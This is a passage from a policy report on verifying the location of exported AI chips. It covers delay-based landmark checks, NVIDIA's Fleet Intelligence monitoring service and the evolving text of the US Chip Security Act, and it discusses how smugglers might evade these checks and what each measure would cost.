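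Calibration also assumes that the owner's connection is no better than the ordinary internet. Brass and Aarne point out that a fast private line would break this assumption, and that most of the research ignores the possibility. With such a line, a calibrated estimate would place the chip closer to the landmark than it is. The fixed limits are safer here because light travels no faster in a private fiber line than in any other. A chip in Guangzhou could not use one to appear within 400 km of Singapore. For export enforcement, a crude limit from a nearby landmark is probably more useful than a precise estimate from a distant one.

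Neither approach works well near some borders. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, and light in fiber covers that distance and back in 1 ms. Small delays in ordinary network equipment could hide a difference that small. South Korea's border with North Korea poses a similar problem. China is easier to rule out from Singapore, because its nearest province, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km away. A regulator in Singapore could accept any reply under 20 ms if it assumes signals travel at fiber speed, or under 13 ms if it assumes vacuum speed.

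### The H100 prototype and the cost of a network

Transformer reports that developers successfully demonstrated the method on an AI chip, NVIDIA's H100. The landmarks were servers on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' software in Google's data centers. Landmarks can therefore be rented machines in existing buildings. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". Neither account gives a measured accuracy, so the demonstration is evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but not of how often a chip in a permitted country would pass. NVIDIA has since developed its own optional version, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

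The H100's signing time would be especially useful to know. If signing took 20 ms and the verifier did not subtract that time, no chip in Singapore could pass the 20 ms limit, even one in the room next to the landmark.

The work on the chip's side is mostly software. Each chip needs a securely stored key, a narrow interface for receiving and signing challenges, and a program that communicates with the landmarks. Brass and Aarne think the security modules already in NVIDIA's and AMD's chips could probably do this after a firmware update. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that such a system could be implemented in as little as six months.

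Estimates of the cost have risen since 2024. Brass and Aarne expected that covering the world would take several dozen landmark servers at most. Regions far from restricted countries, such as South America or Western Europe, would need only a few each, while East Asia might need one for each major city. They very tentatively estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 50 servers would cost about $0.4 million to $1.1 million over three years, roughly in line with their estimate of less than $1 million for the whole system over several years.

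Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the firmware at under $1 million and the cost of the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They cite Brass and Aarne's 2024 paper for both figures, but that paper doesn't contain the server range. The range matches another IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year. The newer plan therefore has more servers and a much higher price for each.

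Even the highest estimate, $12.5 million a year, is less than 3 percent of the $450 million budget that BIS requested. But the estimates cover only servers and firmware, not the officials who would have to follow up each time a chip fails to reply quickly. If inconclusive results are common, paying those officials could cost more than the network.

### Why not use satellites?

Satellite positioning would be far more precise. Brass and Aarne put GPS accuracy at about 3 to 100 meters in most cases, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods. But a GPS receiver calculates its own position from radio signals, and civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and easy to imitate. A chip could sign the position it calculated, but the signature would show only that this chip had reported it. In 2013, a University of Texas team used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course, and the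 ship's instruments showed nothing unusual. In 2018, researchers built equipment that could fake GPS signals for about $200.

GPS signals are also too weak to reach most chips through the walls and metal of a data center. Receivers that resist false signals need extra parts, such as several antennas, and Brass and Aarne doubt these would fit on an AI chip. Encrypted satellite signals exist but are reserved for military use.

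Europe's Galileo satellites can help because they broadcast signals that a receiver can authenticate. The unsigned outline suggests combining these signals with delay measurements at data centers near borders, where delay alone may not show which country a chip is in. The owner would have to agree to install an antenna.

A false satellite signal can make a chip appear to be anywhere on Earth. An owner who tampers with the reply delay can make the chip look farther from the landmark, but cannot make it look closer than the speed of light in a vacuum allows, as long as the key and the landmark are secure.

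### Silent chips

The method misses diversions from a warehouse or during shipping because a chip cannot reply until someone has installed and connected it. A smuggler who takes chips straight from the port to China can keep them offline or block the challenges, without having to fool a landmark.

Honest owners also block the landmarks' messages, because firewalls normally reject unexpected messages from outside. The outline would therefore require owners to configure their networks to let these messages through. Some data centers have no internet connection, often for good security reasons. Their chips would fail to reply, just as smuggled ones would, and a regulator would need to send an inspector or ask the owner to send in a chip.

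A regulator can learn from a chip's silence only if it knows that the chip exists and should be replying. Brass and Aarne would therefore combine location checks with a registry like the one Shavit proposed, but theirs would also list where each chip is supposed to be. The regulator could set a date by which a newly exported chip must send its first reply. A missed deadline would expose a diversion in transit, but only after the chips had arrived somewhere else.

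BIS could assemble part of such a list without new technology. CNAS (2025) proposes that the agency use its existing powers to require notice whenever controlled AI chips are exported or re-exported, or change owners. Location checks would then show which listed chips had gone missing, and the records would identify the companies that sold them. The outline would also require owners to report when they resell or retire a chip.

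A registry also makes false locations harder to sustain, because a smuggler has to make a chip appear to be at the site where its owner registered it, rather than just somewhere outside China. Brass and Aarne think this would force smugglers to obtain large numbers of chips with registered locations close to where they intend to use them.

### Stolen keys and dishonest landmarks

The method assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's private key. Someone who had the key could use any computer near the landmark to send a quick, correctly signed reply, whatever had happened to the chip. Timing would not reveal this, because the reply would come from nearby.

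Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their proof of concept re-identified individual GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. A real system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips and keep recognizing them as they aged. It would also have to measure each chip quickly enough not to distort the reply delay.

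Landmarks are ordinary servers, and an attacker who controlled one could report false times. Brass and Aarne cite a 2021 study in which manipulating a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would give more precise locations, but the Chinese government could easily gain access to them. A system meant only to confirm that chips are outside China does not need them.

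Sheng, Sevani and colleagues designed *BFT-PoLoc* to stay accurate even if some participants are dishonest. This requires several landmarks that can check one another. If a regulator cleared chips using only the nearest landmark, as in the Osaka example, one compromised server would be enough to clear every chip in the region.

If an export rule simply requires a chip to reply within 20 ms, an owner who adds a delay only makes the chip more likely to fail the test. Added delays are a greater threat to systems that estimate where a computer is. In 2010 researchers used them against such a system to shift a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection.

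More landmarks close to the data centers would shrink the circles, clear more of the honest owners and leave less room for tampering. They would also cost more, and each would be another machine to protect.

### Adding a few inspections

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studied location verification in a 2026 report and a separate cost-benefit analysis. It found that delay-based checks and physical inspections are the two best methods, and that delay-based checks are more cost-effective. It concluded that the most effective approach would probably combine a delay-based system with a small number of inspections. CSET's support carries some weight because much of the case for delay-based checks comes from a different organization, IAPS, which published both Brass and Aarne's proposal and Avellar and Grunewald's survey.

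The two methods complement each other because they have different weaknesses. Landmarks can test thousands of chips every day, but the tests don't show who holds the key. An inspector can examine the actual machine, even if it has no internet connection, but can visit only a few sites a year.

Suppose a regulator runs delay checks on chips at 1,000 data centers, and the chips at 950 of them pass. Inspectors could visit the other 50 and a random sample of the 950. If 5 percent of the sites that passed had found a way to cheat, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. The regulator would make 110 visits instead of 1,000. Inspectors who visited a cheating site would still have to uncover the cheating.

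Avellar and Grunewald also favor layers, with delay checks running continuously and video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Neither layer has to be perfect to be useful. Brass and Aarne compare an imperfect location check to a spam filter, which catches the careless majority and misses some skilled senders. They expect it to deter companies that fear exposure, and probably also front companies that are willing to cheat but need to stay hidden, since they would have to keep every reply plausible. The check would not stop a government that doesn't mind getting caught, though it would add cost and trouble.

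The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* adds that a large data center would be especially hard to hide, because its owner would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument when the method is stealing keys, which someone would have to extract from each chip, but a weaker one when it is tampering with the network, since all the chips in a building may share one connection.

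Honest owners may have reasons to take part. Brass and Aarne stress that the method lets an owner prove a claim about roughly where a chip is, but does not let an outsider monitor the chip against the owner's will. O'Gara and colleagues see it as a cheap way for companies to show that they still have their chips, which could reduce the burden of complying with export rules. Brass and Aarne hope it would also reduce the need for license requirements covering whole countries. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that without location verification, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. This argument leaves out inspections and return requests, which are slower but available now.

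### Chips rented from another country

A Chinese company can use a chip without smuggling it, by renting one over the internet from a data center in, say, the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the water from Singapore. That chip would reply to the Singapore landmark within a few milliseconds and pass the check, because it is where its owner says it is. The check measures only the landmark's distance to the chip, so it cannot detect that the customer is in China.

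This is a large gap. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that such rented access supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. The unsigned outline says that remote use is outside its scope and needs other forms of enforcement. To enforce the limit that BIS set on such rentals in November 2026, officials will need the data centers' customer records. They could at least use a location check to learn which data centers have the chips, and so whose records to request.

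## NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service

NVIDIA's own location software is part of Fleet Intelligence, a product that data-center operators use to monitor their GPUs. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server. It collects readings from the chips and sends them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, and the operator views the results on a web page. NVIDIA announced the product in December 2025 as an optional tool for keeping chips running well. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it, so that they could show BIS which chips they have and where the chips are.

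Fleet Intelligence is a finished product with public documentation, while Shavit's fingerprints and FlexHEG are still designs. Unlike LHR, it sends reports and does not slow the chip.

### From the chip to the dashboard

NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a page of the agent's documentation, and NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describe the path of the data:

1. The operator creates an enrollment token, a kind of password, on NVIDIA's website and uses it to register the agent. The server appears in the operator's inventory one to five minutes later.
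2. The agent gets the GPU's readings from the driver, by way of NVIDIA's standard monitoring software. It also reads the state of the host's processor, memory, disks and network.
3. It works out whether each component is healthy and makes the results available on the server itself.
4. If the operator has turned on remote export, the agent also sends the results to NVIDIA's cloud service.
5. The service displays them on a dashboard and alerts the operator to faults.

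According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent collects 45 items that describe the machine, including each GPU's serial number, the firmware, driver and operating system versions, the hostname, and the machine's private and public network addresses. None of the 45 is the name of a program, an AI model or a customer.

The recurring measurements include clock speed, temperature, power, memory use and errors. They also include the amount of data that passes between GPUs over NVLink and how much of the time the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI work, are busy. Rahman and Tajdari detected training with similar readings, without the NVLink figures. NVIDIA says it collects these measurements for performance analysis and does not mention classifying workloads. The default rate of one report a minute would miss the brief dips in power that help identify training, but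 the operator can raise the rate to once a second, so the same data could in principle feed a classifier.

NVIDIA's *Configuration* gives the default schedule:

| Data | Default frequency | Range the operator can set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurements, events and health checks | Every minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
| Inventory of the machine | Every hour | 5 minutes or longer |
| Attestation | Every 24 hours | 5 minutes or longer |

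The operator can also switch off the inventory or the attestation, or leave the measurements out of the reports. These options are reasonable in a voluntary tool, but an audit would need fixed settings, or at least a record of any changes. Version 1.6 is a small step toward this, because the agent now reports how often it checks the machine.

By default, the agent keeps measurements on the server for 24 hours and NVIDIA's cloud service keeps its data for 365 days, but the customer can change both periods. NVIDIA does not mention a separate archive for auditors.

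The service reports mainly to the operator. When a cloud company rents machines to a tenant, both the company and the tenant can receive alerts about those machines. NVIDIA hosts the service and gathers what it calls anonymous signals about faults from all its users to predict failures. The documentation does not describe any direct channel to BIS. An auditor would presumably get a report from the operator, who can download the inventory as a spreadsheet or, since version 1.5, request a PDF digitally signed by NVIDIA.

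### What the chip signs

The GPU signs only the attestation data. In its post announcing the service's general release, NVIDIA explains that the agent collects signed measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration and sends them to a separate NVIDIA server. The server compares them with the values NVIDIA recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

The other readings reach NVIDIA through the driver and the agent, and NVIDIA does not describe any chip signature on them. Suppose the dashboard lists a Blackwell GPU that passed attestation this morning, is drawing 900 watts and has a Malaysian network address. The chip's attestation covers its identity and firmware, but the wattage and address come from software on the owner's computer. The lack of a signature hardly matters to an operator looking for overheating servers, who has no reason to falsify the readings,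 but it matters a good deal to an export inspector, who must consider that the owner may be lying.

NVIDIA's signature on the PDF report shows that the report came from its service and that nobody has edited it since, which is an improvement on a spreadsheet. But if a server sent false data, NVIDIA would sign a report containing it.

The inventory can also contain unintentional errors. Version 1.3 fixed a bug that had caused duplicate serial numbers to appear for GB200 GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. The duplicates would have caused problems for an inspector matching serial numbers against sales records.

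### Support for older chips

The service covers more generations of chips than its attestation check does:

| Generation | Fleet Intelligence | Attestation within the service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ampere (A100) | Since version 1.4 | Not announced |
| Ada Lovelace (L40, L40S) | Since version 1.4 | Not announced |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

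For an H100, the service provides an inventory entry and a stream of measurements. The entry comes from the owner's software, with no signed proof that it corresponds to a real H100. An inspector who wanted stronger evidence would need a separate attestation or an in-person examination of the chip.

The H100's lack of attestation support seems to be a limitation of the service rather than the chip. The H100 has a device key, and the delay-based prototype showed that it can sign a challenge. In a Reuters report carried by The Standard in December 2025, an NVIDIA official said that Blackwell has more security features for attestation than Hopper and Ampere, and that the company was examining options for the older generations. At the service's general release, NVIDIA still listed only Blackwell and Vera Rubin for attestation.

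The older chips matter because smugglers have been moving them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined trade between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of NVIDIA GPUs moving along smuggling routes in the region. These were A100s, H100s and AD102-series chips from the Ada Lovelace generation, none of which the service can attest. The share of chips it can attest will grow as operators replace old hardware, but this will not extend attestation to the H100s and H200s already installed abroad.

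### How the service estimates location

NVIDIA has published much less about location than about temperature, and the Reuters report is the main source for the method. According to the report, the software would use the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, which is the principle Brass and Aarne proposed, and would draw on the GPU's confidential-computing functions. The NVIDIA official said the precision would be comparable to that of other internet-based services. Reuters added that the result could indicate which country a chip was in.

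If so, the estimate would probably be good enough to distinguish Malaysia from China in most cases, but not to confirm that a chip is in a particular building. NVIDIA has not published an error rate or the number and positions of its servers. It also has not said whether the chip signs each timed reply. Without that signature, a quick reply would show only that some computer, not necessarily the one containing the chip, was near the server.

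The product's documentation does not settle the matter. NVIDIA's list of collected data has no field for location or delay. The closest is the public network address, which many websites use to guess a visitor's country. But the address identifies a network connection rather than a physical location, so a company that sends all its traffic through a head office in Singapore may appear to have its servers there. The agent has an ordinary setting for routing traffic this way.

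The dashboard also groups machines into "compute zones", which can represent data centers, states or countries. In version 1.1 the customer created the zones and assigned machines to them by hand, so a zone was a label chosen by the customer. Since version 1.4.1 the agent has assigned machines to zones automatically. The release notes do not explain what information it uses.

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that the system gathers the locations of individual accelerators but that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer. This could mean that the location check is a separate option, or that NVIDIA calculates a position on its own servers for only some customers, and the documentation is consistent with both. A regulator would need to know which is true, because an address reported by host software is much weaker evidence than a timed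 reply signed by the chip.

### From an option to a requirement

NVIDIA at first avoided describing the software as a way to track chips. Its December 2025 statement to reporters referred to monitoring the "health, integrity and inventory" of a fleet, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could locate a GPU. In its own announcement that month, NVIDIA called the service opt-in and customer-installed and did not mention exports. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates the general release to May 11, 2026. The service was free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data-center GPUs.

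The first reported requirement to enroll in the service came in November 2026. According to the Bloomberg report, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners, a status that brings NVIDIA's endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. The service remained voluntary for everyone else. NVIDIA had not said whether existing partners would have to enroll to keep their status.

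NVIDIA went further in its November 30 statement, saying it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power. NVIDIA described the service as a tool customers can use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery. The purpose was now to combat smuggling and diversion, which the announcement a year earlier had not mentioned.

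It is unclear how many companies the requirement covers. NVIDIA's wording could mean every neocloud outside the United States, but CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reported that it applies to "some" of them. TecnoAndroid pointed out that NVIDIA had not said when the requirement would start or how audits would check location. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* noted that the company had not disclosed any penalties.

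The requirement is NVIDIA's own, so for now the pressure to comply comes from its control over supply. That pressure could be considerable, since a neocloud that cannot buy new GPUs will struggle to stay in business, but NVIDIA would have to be willing to turn away a paying customer. Three days after the statement, chief executive Jensen Huang presented Fleet Intelligence to a Senate committee as a way to detect and prevent diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Such scrutiny gives NVIDIA an obvious reason to announce strict measures, and it has left out the details that would show how strict they are.

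NVIDIA also said on November 30 that the service covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that the number was growing. News reports repeat this figure without an independent count. NVIDIA did not say how many of the GPUs are outside the United States or how many can attest. For comparison, it says it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud business, DGX Cloud. The figure shows that the software works on a large scale, but not that the service has caught any diverted chips, since its use was entirely voluntary until recently.

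### An operator who wants an inventory

A company with 10,000 GPUs in three data centers and no common monitoring system might learn that a chip is failing only when a customer's job crashes. NVIDIA designed Fleet Intelligence to show such a company which machines are idle, overheating or using the wrong driver, and to suggest what to do about errors. It works with any job-scheduling software. Lambda, a US cloud company that tried the service before its general release, told NVIDIA that the alerts caught both active failures and early warning signs, though this is a customer's endorsement in NVIDIA's own post.

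The company could use the same inventory in an export audit. It could show BIS a year of reports from each machine, with daily attestations for the newer GPUs. Inspectors could then check a small sample on site, which would be less work for both sides than counting all 10,000.

A company that does not want to share data with NVIDIA can run the agent in an offline mode, which writes the measurements to files on the company's own server. The company would keep most of the benefits of monitoring, but the files would be much less useful to an auditor, because the company could edit them and they would lack the pass-or-fail result from NVIDIA's attestation server.

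### A smuggler who never installs the agent

A smuggler can choose not to install the agent. NVIDIA's documentation does not suggest that a GPU needs the agent to run, so the chip would work normally in Shenzhen and NVIDIA would receive no data. The service is weaker in this respect than offline licensing, because a chip under offline licensing stops working without a license.

The new requirement helps only if somebody compares enrollments with sales. Suppose NVIDIA's records show 10,000 GPUs going to a neocloud in Malaysia, and the neocloud enrolls 9,400 of them. The other 600 may be awaiting installation, broken, or in China. The service cannot distinguish between these cases, but an inspector would know to ask about the 600 chips. The comparison is harder when chips have passed through server builders and resellers, because NVIDIA may not know who should be enrolling them.

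Installation delays make it even harder. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports that Huang told the senators that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. He acknowledged at the same hearing that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

His account of one customer, Megaspeed, shows what can happen in those months. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating the Singapore-based cloud company over suspected diversion. In November, Huang said NVIDIA had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its GPUs and "counted every one". In December, he told the Senate that Megaspeed had blocked some of NVIDIA's checks. According to the Associated Press, he said NVIDIA came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want every box inspected, and NVIDIA then stopped selling to the company.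 The two statements are compatible if NVIDIA counted the installed GPUs but could not count the boxed ones. Fleet Intelligence would have missed the boxed GPUs too. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said NVIDIA had no proof that the company had smuggled chips.

An enrollment deadline would narrow the gap, but NVIDIA has not announced one. A regulator could set a similar deadline for a chip's first location check.

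The service is more useful against a company that enrolls its chips and later sells them. The agent regularly reports that it is running, and the dashboard shows when it last did so. If 600 GPUs stopped reporting in the same week, NVIDIA could ask why. The cause might be maintenance or a network failure, but NVIDIA would have to ask quickly, because the chips could be driven across a border well before the company's compliance department replied.

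An owner could also keep the agent running but make it report falsely. The daily attestation limits this for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, because the owner cannot forge the chip's signature. The service has no comparable check for Hopper and earlier generations.

### Which of NVIDIA's assurances outsiders can check

NVIDIA says the agent is open source. The code is public, and the listing for an April 2026 version gives its license as Apache 2.0 (NVIDIA, 2026), which lets anyone copy and modify it. Outsiders can therefore read the code to see what the agent collects, and an operator can write a sample of the agent's output to a file and compare it with the code. The public code does not include NVIDIA's cloud service. Nobody outside the company can see how that service turns the data into a location or which NVIDIA employees have access.

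The agent's openness also makes it less useful for enforcement, because the license that allows customers to inspect the code also allows a dishonest customer to alter it. A closed agent would not be much safer, since the owner controls the computer it runs on. For an inspector to trust the measurements, the chip would have to sign them, as it already does for firmware.

Outsiders can check the second assurance, that the agent is read-only, in much the same way. They can search the code for commands that change the GPU's settings and watch what the agent does on a test machine. They would have to repeat these checks for each new version, since it could behave differently.

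The assurance about kill switches is much harder to test because it concerns the GPU, not the agent. "NVIDIA GPUs do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors," NVIDIA wrote in December 2025, repeating a denial it had made that August. Someone who reads the agent's code can establish that the agent has no command for shutting down a chip, but cannot tell whether the firmware or the silicon has a kill switch, and their full designs are not public. Attestation proves only that the firmware is the version NVIDIA approved, so it does not help a customer who suspects NVIDIA itself of including a kill switch.

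NVIDIA's denial of hardware tracking is consistent with offering a service that locates chips, because the service relies on software that the customer installs. In December 2025, customers could decline to install it. A neocloud that now has to install the software to buy GPUs may not be reassured that the tracking isn't built into the hardware.

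## The Chip Security Act

NVIDIA imposed its Fleet Intelligence requirement on its own and could withdraw it the same way. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make some check against diversion a legal condition of exporting AI chips. A timed reply from the chip or an inspector's visit would count, so the bill would not necessarily lead to on-chip reporting.

Members of both parties have backed the Chip Security Act since May 2025. By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, but it was not yet law. Successive drafts of the act gave the Commerce Department more time and more freedom to decide what exporters must do.

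### The route to the defense bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill on May 15, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). A Senate bill of the same name dates from that month. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices work with industry to explore location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The plan did not call for a mandate, but Huizenga presents his bill as directly supporting the plan, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

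The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro arrests. The arrests had given the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed that act every year for half a century, so lawmakers often add measures to it that might never get a vote of their own. Huizenga offered the bill's text as an amendment to the House version in June. In July, Senate leaders planned to include it in a package of agreed changes to their version, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November that the Senate version contained the chip measure.

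Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last holdout. He first signaled his support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that House and Senate leaders and Scott had agreed to include the bill in the defense package with minimal changes. They expected to release the final text within days. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it.

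The bill is therefore likely, but not certain, to become law. The administration had not endorsed it when The Korea Times reported on it, and Eastland notes that the White House often lobbies for changes at this stage. In 2025 NVIDIA, with White House backing, got a different chip measure removed from the defense bill. Until leaders release the final text, Huizenga's June amendment is the most detailed guide to what it will say, though the Senate's wording may differ.

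### How the wording changed

| Clause | May 2025 bills | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First requirement due | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year | One year |
| What the check must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern | Same as March |
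| Accepted methods | No list | Four | Four | Four |
| Duty to report | Yes, on credible information | Yes, on credible information | Yes, when a check fails to rule out diversion | Only if Commerce decides to add one |
| Must Commerce later require better mechanisms? | Yes, if it finds them appropriate | Yes, if it finds them appropriate | No, but it may | No, but it may |

The versions of the bill differ less in the products they cover than in the duties they impose. BIS sorts controlled goods by classification number, and every version covers the numbers for advanced AI chips (3A090) and for computers that contain them (4A090). *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) excludes chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers, as well as central processors and network switch chips. The law would therefore not cover a gaming card, even if its owner used it to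 train AI models.

The May bills defined a "chip security mechanism" very broadly, as almost any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up substitute from July, added a list of acceptable methods. In the June text they are:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips.
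- Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another body that Commerce considers reliable. A US company must keep continuous control of the chips, including repair and disposal.
- Ping-based location verification, the bill's name for the delay-based method, using a trusted landmark server.
- Any other method, or mix of methods, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

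The "attestations" in the June text are written assurances from a company, not signed messages from a chip. One method from the list is enough. Commerce chooses which to require and may vary the requirements by region and company.

The audit option's "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them, as *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out. Rehman has no legal training, but the Super Micro indictment supports the point, since the defendants allegedly had time to fill a warehouse with dummy servers. Commerce could fix this weakness by requiring surprise inspections in its rule.

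### When someone has to tell BIS

The 2025 drafts required the company that held the export license to inform BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the licensed location, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. An August 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) still used this test.

The version the committee approved in March 2026 reversed the burden. Under the clause that Rehman quotes, a company would have to notify BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern, even without evidence of smuggling. The company would first have a reasonable time to check the result or repair the mechanism.

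This test is much easier to trigger. Delay-based checks often fail to clear chips that have not moved, so if Commerce relied on them alone and allowed little time to resolve failures, BIS could receive many reports about such chips. The old test risked producing too few reports, since a company that asked few questions would seldom obtain credible information.

The new test is also narrower in one respect. A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country Commerce adds. Suppose a company ships chips licensed for Malaysia to Thailand. The 2025 drafts required a report once the license holder had credible information about the diversion. Under the 2026 wording, a check that placed the chips in Thailand would confirm they were not in China, and nobody would have to report them under this clause, though the shipment could still violate the license.

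Between March and June, the reporting duty became optional. The committee's version called for a final rule "that includes a reporting requirement", and the June text calls for one that "may include" it. Commerce could therefore require exporters to verify their chips without requiring anyone to report a failed check. But the June text also lets Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and demand the information for that record from anyone involved in the chip's design, sale or distribution. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

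### The timetable

If the president signed the June text on December 31, 2026, the deadlines would fall as follows:

| Latest date | What Commerce must do |
| --- | --- |
| July 29, 2027 | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose, with a schedule for introducing them |
| September 27, 2027 | Publish proposed regulations |
| December 31, 2027 | Issue the final rule and make it a requirement for exports |
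| December 31, 2028 | Report on possible improvements, then repeat the study yearly for three years |
| December 31, 2030 | Require any improvements from the first study that it chooses to adopt |

Commerce could act before these deadlines. Rehman considers the timetable far too slow, and guesses that industry pressure lengthened it. But it is tight for officials, who would have 95 days between the proposed regulations and the final rule to collect comments, revise the requirements and settle how the rule applies in countries that restrict the export of data. The amendment provides no extra money for BIS to do this.

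The June text also ties the first requirement to Commerce's own advice. The committee's March version called for mechanisms that reveal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the June version calls for whatever is consistent with Commerce's recommendations to Congress. If Commerce recommended only audits, it could then satisfy the law with audits.

Commerce could waive the requirements altogether, but only if it found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with the problem of rival foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, compared with seven in the July 2025 draft, and provide figures to support the decision.

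### Confidentiality and the study of workloads

A register of who owns which AI chips, and where the chips are, would be valuable to competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services. The June text makes the information Commerce gathers subject to the confidentiality rules of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind most US export controls on commercial goods. The text also requires Commerce to seek comments on how companies should share the information securely.

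When Commerce designs later, improved mechanisms, it must prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. The June text does not repeat that instruction for the first round of mechanisms. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues more broadly against the bill on security grounds.

Under the original, more ambitious plan for later mechanisms, Commerce was to study "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip was computing, and ways to modify how illegally acquired chips function. Both items appear in the July 2025 draft, but the renumbering around them suggests that the drafters were deleting them. Neither is in the June 2026 text.

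Commerce could still look at workloads, because the study covers any method the department considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. But removing the item made it easier for supporters to argue that the law concerns where chips are and not what they do.

### A shipment to Malaysia

Suppose that in early 2028, with the June text in force, a US server builder wants to ship 8,000 Blackwell GPUs to a Malaysian cloud company. BIS's November 2026 rule requires a license for such a shipment unless an exception for certain US-related parties applies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The Act would leave that license requirement in place and also require a security mechanism.

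The July 2025 draft would have required location verification to be in place before the chips left. The June text requires exported chips to be "secured by" a mechanism, and an audit at the buyer's site can happen only after they arrive. The exporter would therefore need an arrangement that Commerce accepts. Delay-based checks would presumably require firmware that can respond to challenges and a landmark server close enough to be useful, while audits would require a plan for a site visit.

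The company-statement option would be hard to use here because it depends on a US company keeping control of the chips. A US cloud provider could use it for its own data center in Johor, but a Malaysian buyer that runs its own machines could not.

If Commerce requires delay-based checks from a landmark in Singapore, the landmark's operator could be NVIDIA, a contractor or BIS, because the June text does not specify one. Commerce may also verify the chips' location and ownership itself. Whether Fleet Intelligence would qualify depends on details that NVIDIA has not published.

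Suppose that 7,900 of the GPUs reply within a few milliseconds and 100 do not. The cloud company investigates and finds 60 still in boxes and 30 behind a badly configured firewall. It fixes the firewall, and those 30 pass. It cannot find the other ten. If the final rule includes a reporting duty, someone would have to tell BIS about the missing ten. The proposed regulations must seek comments on who would have to report.

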